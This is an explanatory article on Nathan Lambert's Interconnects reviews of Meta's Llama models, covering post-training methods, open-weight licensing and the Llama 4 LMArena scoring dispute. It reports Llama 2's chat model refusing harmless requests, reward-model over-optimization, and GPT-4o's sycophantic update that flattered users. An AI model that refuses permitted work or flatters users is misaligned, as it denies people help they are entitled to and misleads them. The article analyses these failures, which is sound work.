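# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects commentary on Meta's Llama models and the Llama 4 controversy

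## Nathan Lambert, Interconnects and the Llama series

Llama is a series of large language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta released the first version in February 2023 and the second in July of that year. Since the second version, most people and businesses have been able to download the trained models, run them on their own machines and train them further if they accept Meta's licence. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, sends text to a model that runs on OpenAI's servers.

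Nathan Lambert is an American researcher who trains language models and writes Interconnects, a newsletter about them. He reviewed Llama 2 on the day of its release and Llama 4 two days after its release. His reviews deal mainly with how Meta trained the models after pretraining, what the licences allow, and what Meta gains by giving away such expensive models. His own work training models gives his judgments their technical value, but it also gives him interests of his own.

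### Lambert's career and interests

Lambert went to Berkeley in August 2017 for a doctorate on microscopic mechanical devices, but decided on arrival that he should be working on AI and spent the next years talking his way into the field, as he recounts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. One of his two advisers worked at Meta's research arm, according to *Nathan Lambert*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote a blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training models towards answers that people prefer. The post went viral, and Hugging Face asked him to form a team around the subject.

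He held that job when Llama 2 appeared. Hugging Face was working with Meta to offer the model on its platform, and Lambert said in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Llama 2*, that this had given him some details in advance. In his own review, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, he told readers he had read the paper early.

In October 2023 Lambert moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where he became the lead for post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Ai2 trains its Olmo models from scratch and publishes their data and code along with the models. Its Tülu series consists of post-training recipes. For Tülu 3, in autumn 2024, Lambert's team started from Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to beat Meta's own post-training of it.

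Lambert left Ai2 at the start of June 2026. The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists the audio version of his farewell under 2 June. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on the open science of frontier AI, according to Interconnects' description of itself, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

Interconnects comes out one to three times a week. Its more than 300 posts are essays, reviews of new models, interviews with researchers and surveys of open models. Paying subscribers also get monthly round-ups of new models and datasets. In December Lambert added a monthly conversation with Florian Brand (Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*). The newsletter takes no advertising, and Lambert says he invests only in index funds. Since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, an American company that trains open models, and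 to Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data made by human experts.

Throughout his reviews, Lambert wants open models to flourish, partly because he fears that a few companies will otherwise control the technology, and he wants American ones to lead. He said so outright in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), where he was disappointed with Meta partly because, as an American, he saw the default open models starting to come from other countries. A few months later he began the ATOM Project, a campaign for open models built in the United States. He was still worried when Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip maker Nvidia, which Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called "a major setback" for the American open-model ecosystem.

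Readers can allow for Lambert's incentives and the speed at which he writes. His research depends on companies that release good base models in convenient sizes, so he is likely to rate these releases higher than someone who only wants a chatbot would. He also has reason to judge Meta harshly if it stops supplying them. Within days of his Llama 2 review, he cut his estimate of what Meta paid for one kind of training data from about $20 million to about $8 million and removed a word from the title, a change discussed below. He marked both corrections openly.

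### From base model to assistant

Lambert's reviews keep the base model apart from what Meta did to it afterwards, and several of his verdicts praise one and fault the other. The difference is easiest to see with a single prompt. Suppose someone types: "How do I kill a process on Linux?" (A process is a running program, and to kill it is to make it stop.)

A language model assigns probabilities to text, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates which token comes next. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, two trillion tokens in the case of Llama 2, and keeps adjusting its parameters to improve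 its predictions. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about Linux, but it has learned only to continue documents. Given the prompt, it may answer, or it may just as well produce three more questions of the same sort, because a page of frequently asked questions could continue that way.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write prompts with good answers, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. One example might explain how to find a process's ID and pass it to the kill command. After several thousand such examples, the model responds to a question by answering it.

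Writing example answers is slow, however, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the developer has the model produce two. Answer A gives the command and warns that unsaved work may be lost. Answer B declines to help because killing is wrong. An annotator prefers A, and the prompt, the two answers and the choice together become one item of preference data.

The developer uses many such records to train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict words, has given way to one that produces a single number, the score. In the standard method the difference between two scores stands for the chance that an annotator would choose one answer over the other:

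P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

Next, the developer trains the assistant towards higher scores, which is what RLHF usually means. Lambert described two ways to do this in his posts on Llama 2. In rejection sampling, the model writes a batch of answers to the Linux question, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the best one as if a person had written it. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert judged this the simpler place to start because it uses the reward model less aggressively. The second method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a reinforcement learning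 algorithm that makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert credits Tülu 2, which he helped Ai2 release, as the first public model trained successfully with DPO at 70 billion parameters.

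All of these methods inherit the faults of the judgments behind them. If the annotators' guidelines or the reward model are too cautious, answer B scores well and the assistant learns to refuse. The example comes from the Latent Space podcast, where the host Alessio Fanelli described a user who had asked Llama 2's chat model how to kill a process and had been told that one can't kill things.

Post-training has since expanded. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists a third method alongside SFT and preference training: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term from the Tülu 3 paper. This method replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. An Interconnects survey of recent recipes describes how GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through SFT and then three separate stages of reinforcement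 learning, for reasoning, agentic work and general use. Lambert (2026) says in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main driver of progress in only 18 months. Llama 2 and Llama 3 predate that change, when most of what a company had to disclose was how it handled SFT and preference data.

### Open weights and open source

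On 19 July 2023, a day after Llama 2's release, Lambert removed "open-source" from the title of his post about the model. He had copied the term from Meta. He also added a note that Llama 2 was not open-source because its development and use were not fully open to the public. He later credited Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains fully open models, with calling him out.

In software, "open source" has a settled meaning: the licence lets anyone use, change and share the program, and may not exclude any group of people or field of work. This definition fits language models badly, because a developer can release the weights, the file people download, without releasing the data and training code that produced them. Someone with only the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but can't find out what it was trained on or train it again with one thing changed.

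In March 2024 Lambert tried to sort this out in Interconnects' *The koan of an open-source LLM*. He proposed three classes:

- **Openly trained models**, such as Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia, come with data, training code and weights, and without restrictions on use.
- **Permissible usage models**, such as Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma, come with the weights of the base model and the code to run it, so that others can fine-tune and distribute them.
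- **Closed models** run from GPT-4 to fine-tuned weights that someone has put online with hardly any information.

The middle category was awkward from the start. Lambert put two asterisks beside Llama's name and explained that its licence was "squarely at odds with original open source principles", chiefly over commercial redistribution. He also saw that no committee could settle the definition alone, because one that Meta disliked would spread slowly or not at all, and without companies as rich as Meta there might be no money for open models of any kind. The "koan", or riddle, in the title refers to this problem.

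He thought then that Meta had at least stopped calling Llama open-source. If so, Meta was using the term again four months later, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, defended its releases in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. Lambert (2026) still recommends that piece in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* as one of the clearest statements of why Meta released its models.

Lambert now uses simpler definitions. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) called a model open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained weights, and open-source if the developer also releases the training data and code. He placed Llama in the first group and said that licences with added conditions like Meta's are not open-source licences. He placed some models in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much, but not all, of their training data. Ai2's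 Olmo 3 is at the most open end of this range. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison singled it out because Ai2 released the full training data, the training process and intermediate versions of the model.

### The Llama releases from 2023 to 2025

When Llama 4 came out, Lambert's review listed Meta's open models, with a line or two on most of them. The list starts with OPT, a research model from May 2022 that he considers underrated. The table gives the Llama entries. The list has no verdict on Llama 4, so the table uses the opening of the review instead.

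| Model | Released | Parameters | Lambert's verdict, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Powered the first wave of open chat models |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | The open standard for academic research; some trouble with the chat version, but "a major win" |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | The open standard of its time, with "fantastic base models" |
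| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Much better post-training; the largest was the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion | A weird and very weak vision release |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | 70 billion | Better post-training, but largely a minor update |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Scout: 109 billion, 17 active; Maverick: 400 billion, 17 active | "Feels entirely lost" |

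Meta had also trained a Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters, but held it back after it did worse than the others in safety tests.

Lambert wrote that Molmo, a vision model that appeared on the same day, outshone Llama 3.2. He was not a neutral judge, since Molmo came from Ai2, his employer at the time, and he lists it among his own research. He may still well have been right.

Lambert's broader complaint was that the time between major Llama versions was growing. The release dates support this, with gaps of about five months between Llama 1 and Llama 2, nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and nearly twelve months between Llama 3 and Llama 4.

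The sizes also changed with Llama 4. Every earlier model in the series was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Maverick has 128 experts and 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion, about 4 per cent, are active for any one token. This saves a great deal of computation, and Lambert noted that it let Meta train Llama 4 with less computing power than Llama 3. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because the router may send the next token to any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Maverick takes up about 800 gigabytes and the smallest Llama 3 model about 16.

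This trade-off can suit a company with a data centre. Lambert was thinking of academics and the hobbyists on LocalLlama, a Reddit forum named after Meta's models, who tend to run short of memory first. Earlier Llama models had included versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the smallest Llama 4 had 109 billion. In Interconnects, Lambert instead pointed these users to Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which came in seven sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters.

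## What Llama 2 and Llama 3 revealed about post-training

OpenAI set the pattern for training assistants in March 2022 with InstructGPT, whose recipe was SFT on answers written by people, then a reward model, then PPO. By the time Llama 2 came out in July 2023, AI companies were sharing very little of their research, and outsiders knew mostly from rumour how the leading labs had developed the recipe. *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (Touvron, Martin, Stone et al., 2023) described Meta's version in detail, with numbers for most steps. Lambert spent much of his release-day review on it.

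### The Llama 2 pipeline

Meta began SFT with public instruction datasets, but found that many lacked variety and quality. It set aside millions of their examples, paid vendors for better ones and stopped after collecting 27,540. The team then compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, which were often just as good, and decided to put more of its annotation effort into preference data. In Interconnects, Lambert called the number of SFT examples a win for reproducibility, because it was close to what Anthropic had reported and to the rumours about OpenAI.

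The preference dataset was much larger, with 1,418,091 comparisons, while Anthropic's public set of helpfulness comparisons had 122,387. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last.

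Meta worked in batches because a reward model is reliable only on the kind of answers it was trained on, and each new version of the chat model produces somewhat different ones. Meta gathered fresh comparisons of the latest version's answers before training the next version. Lambert calls this distribution control, and he thought outsiders would find it very hard to reproduce.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. A clear explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to sell people cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

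Both reward models learned from pairs of answers. If σ stands for the formula given earlier, which turns the difference between two scores into a predicted chance, the usual loss for a pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Meta subtracted a margin, m, which was larger when the annotator had expressed a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

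Suppose the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one. With no margin (m = 0), the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. With m = 1, it is −log σ(0), or 0.69, the same as for two tied answers with no margin. The added margin makes training push the scores apart almost twice as hard.

Lambert thought the margin was a logical addition, provided the annotators' ratings weren't too noisy. It made little difference when Touvron and colleagues tried margins of up to 1 and up to 3 on the helpfulness model. The smaller margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1 per cent to 80.4 per cent and average accuracy from 62.5 per cent to 63.0 per cent. With the larger margin, the figures were 80.7 per cent and 62.9 per cent.

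With these reward models, Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. It used only rejection sampling for the first four and added PPO for the last. It ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on that model's best answers. During PPO, the safety model supplied the reward when a prompt had a safety tag or an answer scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness model supplied it otherwise. Meta also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point. In his follow-up post, Lambert described this penalty as keeping the model near answers written by people, but Meta's formula compares the model being trained with the original model.

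The third version of Llama 2-Chat got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from the second version, and largely fixed the problem by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues described this as forgetting, while Lambert saw it as overfitting to the reward model.

Early versions also stopped following standing instructions, such as a request to act as Napoleon, as a conversation went on. Meta devised Ghost Attention to fix this. It attached the instruction to every user message while generating training dialogues, then deleted it from all but the first message before training on them. In Meta's test, the ordinary model got such details right 10 per cent of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth, while the model trained with Ghost Attention still got them right every time at turn 20. Lambert liked the trick but told Interconnects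 readers that it wasn't important to implement.

### What the paper confirmed, and what the data cost

Lambert thought the Llama 2 paper mattered because Meta had publicly confirmed that techniques its competitors were rumoured to use really worked. Friends at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him that the reward model was the key to RLHF, and Meta wrote in the paper that reward model accuracy was one of the most important proxies for the final model's quality.

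He also thought this was the first paper to claim that RLHF raises the limit of what a model can do, while other groups presented it more as a tool for style or safety. Meta argued that a model trained on human answers copies the bad ones along with the good, and can't write better than the best annotator. But people can still judge between two answers that are better than anything they could write.

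Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2 won 36 per cent of the comparisons and tied 31.5 per cent, so the two were about level. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the result fits Lambert's verdict that an open model had reached ChatGPT's level except in coding. Other developers couldn't easily repeat the work because Meta released neither its reward models nor its preference data. Lambert found this especially annoying because Meta had said how much the reward model mattered.

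The data was also expensive. Lambert first estimated that the comparisons cost over $20 million, assuming roughly market rates. He cut that to about $8 million after noticing that he had confused prompts with turns, since each conversation had about four turns. He kept his estimate for the whole project at $20 million to $45 million. He did not update the summary at the top of his review, which still gives about $25 million for preference data.

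### Why Llama 2 refused harmless requests

Users soon found that the chat model refused innocent questions, including one about how to make spicy mayo as well as the one about killing a process. Lambert attributed this to too much RLHF. During RLHF, developers mainly track whether the reward is rising, but the reward models matched human choices on held-out data only 65 to 75 per cent of the time, because they had learned from a noisy mixture of many people's preferences. If training goes on too long, the assistant overdoes whatever the reward model scores highly, even where broader tests would show it getting worse. Lambert's team at Hugging Face was trying to catch this by running other benchmarks after every pass through the training data.

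His accuracy range was, if anything, slightly too high. On Meta's own test data, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2 per cent of the time and the safety model 64.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the error came from pairs that the annotators could hardly tell apart, where both models scored about 55 per cent. On the clearest pairs, the helpfulness model scored 80.7 per cent and the safety model 94.3 per cent.

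Meta itself attributed the false refusals to its safety data. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying how many of about 100,000 safety examples they added, from none to all. They then tested each version on 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. Versions trained on more safety data refused more of these prompts, with rates rising from 15 to 27 per cent. Lambert cited the upper figure in his follow-up. False refusals also rose on ordinary prompts, but only to about 0.05 per cent, or eight cases. In one, the user asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and invited her out for a slice. The model declined and objected to the word "abomination". Meta conceded that "in some instances, our safety tuning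 goes too far".

Meta's experiment is better evidence than anything Lambert offered, because it varied the safety data and held the helpfulness data fixed. The models also made only two passes through their data, so refusals can evidently rise without the prolonged optimization Lambert suspected. Meta also checked for over-optimization by comparing its scores with those from a more general reward model, and did not see the two diverge.

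Lambert may still have been partly right. Another of Meta's test questions asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The safety reward model gave 0.53 to an answer that at least treated it as food, and 0.92 to one that warned against sexual activity with a pan. Training a model to earn such scores teaches it to refuse, and more training could well make it refuse more often. To measure this effect, someone would have to vary the length of RLHF while keeping the data the same.

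### Llama 3: more computing power and a simpler loop

Meta trained the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens each. Researchers call the balance between model size and data that gives the best result for a given training budget "Chinchilla-optimal", after a DeepMind model. In Interconnects' *Llama 3*, Lambert put the optimal amount of data for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, so Meta had used about 75 times as much. Meta did this deliberately, because the extra training is a one-off cost, while a small model saves money every time someone uses it.

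Lambert saw no sign that Meta was unusually efficient. He estimated each model's training computation by multiplying its active parameters by its training tokens, and compared this with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 largely followed the same trend as other open models. Meta seemed to have more computing power, which he called "the simplest way to win".

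Meta published the details that July, along with Llama 3.1, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Pretraining the 405-billion-parameter model took almost 50 times as much computation as pretraining the largest Llama 2, which supports Lambert's reading. Meta's Llama Team also credited better and more varied data. Lambert's measure also puts small models like the 8-billion-parameter one at a disadvantage, because training a small model far past the optimal point yields less for each unit of training computation. Meta accepted this to get a model that takes little computation to run.

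The July paper also provides a test of Lambert's earlier guess about post-training. In April, Meta had named four methods (SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO) without explaining how they fitted together. Lambert guessed that each model went through SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and PPO, in that order, though he allowed that each size might have used only one of DPO and PPO.

According to the Llama Team, Meta ran six rounds of post-training, collecting new preference data in each. For rejection sampling, the best current model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt. Meta used the selected answers, along with other examples, for SFT, and then applied DPO, mainly with the newest comparisons. Meta had also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of how well models follow precise instructions.

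Lambert was therefore right to put DPO after rejection sampling and wrong to expect PPO at the end, at least for Llama 3.1, the version that all the paper's results are for. But he was guessing about the April models, which may well have used PPO, as Meta had announced.

The Llama Team also dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the data grew. The team discarded pairs of similar answers and trained only on pairs where the annotator had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better". For some prompts, annotators edited the winning answer, which gave the reward model a third, still better example.

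To limit false refusals, Meta added borderline prompts to both the SFT and the preference data and adjusted the mixture for each model size. It reported low rates of both unsafe answers and false refusals, though on internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. This remedy follows from Meta's explanation of the Llama 2 problem, but the results don't rule out Lambert's, because Meta had also stopped using PPO.

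### The recipe of 2024

Nvidia and Apple also published accounts of their post-training that summer, Nvidia for a model called Nemotron 340B and Apple for the models behind Apple Intelligence. Lambert compared them with Meta's in Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* and concluded that the industry had a new standard pipeline. It rested on four assumptions:

- Models can write better training examples than people can, especially for hard tasks.
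- RLHF can scale much further than SFT.
- The best model takes several rounds of generating data and training on it.
- Filtering the data matters more than anything else.

People were now needed mainly to compare answers. Lambert quoted Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, as saying he would spend his whole alignment data budget on preferences. Lambert estimated that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. His earlier estimate, in April, was about $10 million, which comes to about $1 for each of the ten million annotated examples Meta had mentioned. His corrected estimate for Llama 2 comes to about $5.60 per comparison. These unit prices are so far apart that his totals are useful only as orders of magnitude.

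The three companies' overall processes were more alike than their algorithms. Meta used DPO with adjustments to keep training stable, Nvidia used a version weighted by a reward model, and Apple used its own reinforcement learning method. Lambert told readers not to fixate on these choices, which he thought came down mostly to simplicity. He thought DPO was easier to scale but methods closer to PPO could ultimately perform better. The three did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which had led the field, so his claim that top labs worked this way relied partly on rumour.

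Meta's experience with code supports the first assumption only if the model's output is checked. The Llama Team found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. So the team had the model write programs and tests, ran them, and returned any errors for it to correct. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but later corrected, and only dialogues that passed every check went into the training data. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples by this and other methods.

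Earlier in 2024, Lambert had claimed that an open GPT-4 wouldn't match OpenAI's. Llama 3.1 led him to write that he had been right that outsiders wouldn't get the data, but wrong about the model. Meta's figures support his admission. Its largest model scored 87.3 per cent on MMLU, against 85.1 for GPT-4, and 73.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 64.5. By then, however, OpenAI had the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 89.1 and 76.6 respectively.

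### What replaced it

Lambert reviewed this history in mid-2026 with Finbarr Timbers, a researcher he had recruited to Ai2, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. The table follows their account except for Llama 2, because Lambert describes PPO in every round, while Meta reported using it only at the end.

| Model | Date | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
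| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, then five rounds of RLHF: rejection sampling, with PPO added in the last |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Brief SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on the best results, more reinforcement learning |
| MiMo Flash V2 | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |

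Lambert's standard pipeline of 2024 was current for only about six months. With R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek made reinforcement learning on checkable answers the main source of improvement. SFT became largely a way to prepare a model for this training, and DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes. This fits Lambert's earlier view that DPO had the lower ceiling.

Training for mathematics, code and agentic work in a single run eventually made gains in one area reduce performance in another. To avoid this, Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for each area of MiMo Flash V2 and merged them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this method, the general model writes its own answer to a problem, and the specialist for that subject computes the probabilities it would have given each token. Training then moves the general model's probabilities towards the specialist's.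 DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have since used more than ten specialists each.

Lambert thinks the method spread partly because it suits large organizations, where separate teams can build specialists at the same time. But Nvidia found that specialists trained in very different ways didn't combine well, a problem it ran into because it was developing them in parallel with the general model. Microsoft didn't use the method for MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026. Instead, it used solutions written by three specialists for SFT, followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning.

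Human preferences now play a much smaller part in post-training than they did in Llama 2 and Llama 3. Timbers suspects this is partly fashion, since Nvidia still got large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super.

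## The Llama 4 score on LMArena

Human preferences also determine the rankings on LMArena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By 2025 the press and AI companies treated its leaderboard as the standard way to compare chat models. Meta made a high ranking there the main selling point of Llama 4, but nobody could download the model that had earned it.

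### How votes become a rating

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain as part of a long critique of the site. It gives each model a strength, π, and predicts the result of a vote from the two strengths:

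P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A should win 60 per cent of the votes between them. LMArena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to the scale of Elo, the chess rating system it used at first. On that scale, only the gap between two ratings matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

This is the same formula that turns reward model scores into predicted choices, except for the units. A model with a 40-point lead is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^−0.1), or about 56 per cent, of the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead about 64 per cent. A model can therefore rank well above another and still lose four in ten votes to it.

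The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided they have opponents in common. It assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of a model's results, an assumption that became important in the argument over Meta's testing.

### Why style wins votes

LMArena voters pick the answer they like, whatever the reason. They can see at once that a long answer is thorough, neatly laid out and friendly, but checking it takes work if they don't know the subject. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in criticizing free ones, lists longer answers, bold headings with bullet points, and emojis as the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. Its example is Meta's arena model answering "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but without giving the time.

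The prompts are also an unusual sample. Singh and colleagues say that the site's users lean towards developers and that its 12,000-character limit on prompts rules out many long documents. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

OpenAI had its own problem with friendliness three weeks after the Llama 4 release. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI later conceded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thought this signal was probably too easy to over-optimize, much as he had suspected of the reward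 models for Llama 2.

### The release and the correction

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. Lambert found a weekend "utterly bizarre" for such an important launch, and a change in Meta's public code suggested to him that the company had originally planned to release it on Monday. In its announcement, Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

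The word "experimental" was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) first reported that Maverick itself was in second place, then added a correction saying he had overlooked the word. Over the next two days, many users noticed that the Maverick available elsewhere behaved very differently from the one on LMArena, even with the system prompt Meta recommended.

LMArena replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It wrote that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to test the released version too. It also changed its leaderboard policies to prevent similar confusion.

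In the battles, experimental Maverick gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In LMArena's ranking with "style control", which tries to remove the effect of features such as length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. These features therefore explain only part of its success, although a warm or flattering tone may be harder to correct for than length.

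On 12 April The Decoder reported that the released Maverick ranked 32nd. If the two versions shared a base model, as their names imply, Meta's chat tuning accounted for a difference of about thirty places. The Decoder cautioned that score differences were often marginal and the order sometimes odd, with the older Qwen 2.5 ranking above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

### What Lambert objected to

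Lambert published his review on 7 April, before LMArena had ranked the released model. He wrote "Sneaky" above Meta's chart of LMArena scores and called the results "fake". The votes were real, and Meta had said in the announcement and in small print under the chart that they were for an experimental version. "Fake" fairly describes only the advertising, because Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of a model that people who downloaded Llama 4 would not get.

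He was just as annoyed that Meta had kept the tested model to itself, which he called "a major slight to Meta's community". He had seen many open models become worse at mathematics and code when they were tuned for the arena. If Meta had released experimental Maverick, outsiders could have measured whether the same had happened to it.

Lambert much preferred the version of Maverick that Meta released. He found it "quite smart", with a reasonable tone, while the arena version had a "juvenile" character and was the easiest one to find and talk to. Meta's tuning of the arena version had won over anonymous voters but put off the technical readers Meta most needed to impress, and Lambert thought that version damaged the release's technical reputation.

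Early independent tests partly supported his favourable verdict. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave Maverick 49 points, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four fewer than the latest DeepSeek V3, which uses more than twice as many active parameters. Maverick did badly on long documents, though. Meta had advertised a limit of one million tokens, but on Fiction.live's test of questions about complicated stories, Maverick answered 28.1 per cent correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

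Some of the poor early results came from the way people ran or graded the models. When Willison asked Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, to summarize a discussion, one service returned 20,000 tokens of repetitive nonsense and another returned a short but usable summary. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Lambert also suspected hosting problems. These problems don't explain the gap on LMArena, where Meta had entered a different model.

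A year earlier, when Llama 3 came out, Lambert had told Interconnects readers that the best way to judge Meta's post-training was to watch the 70-billion-parameter chat model on the same leaderboard. That advice assumed that voters could recognize good post-training and that the model they voted on was the one people could download. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the downloadable one, and the episode also gave Lambert reason to doubt that voters could recognize good post-training.

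### Test sets, custom variants and Meta's defence

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test sets of standard benchmarks. A model that has seen the questions and answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the models' uneven quality to services that had not finished setting them up, because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready.

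The LMArena affair isn't evidence for or against this accusation. A developer can tune a model to please voters without leaked answers, and the published battles show only what kind of responses won. The Artificial Analysis index can't settle the matter either, because it includes benchmarks whose questions are public, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

Meta acknowledged tuning a version for conversation. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena", as quoted by AINews, and that the company often tried several variants. The spokesperson added that Meta had now released its own version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised the score without releasing the model.

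LMArena's rules did not forbid custom variants, and its statement did not name any rule that Meta had broken. Singh and colleagues found that the site did not require companies to release every model they submitted, or guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers. A few weeks after that statement, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. If that was its policy, LMArena had failed to apply it to the Llama 4 model that scored 1417, one of the most prominent entries of the year.

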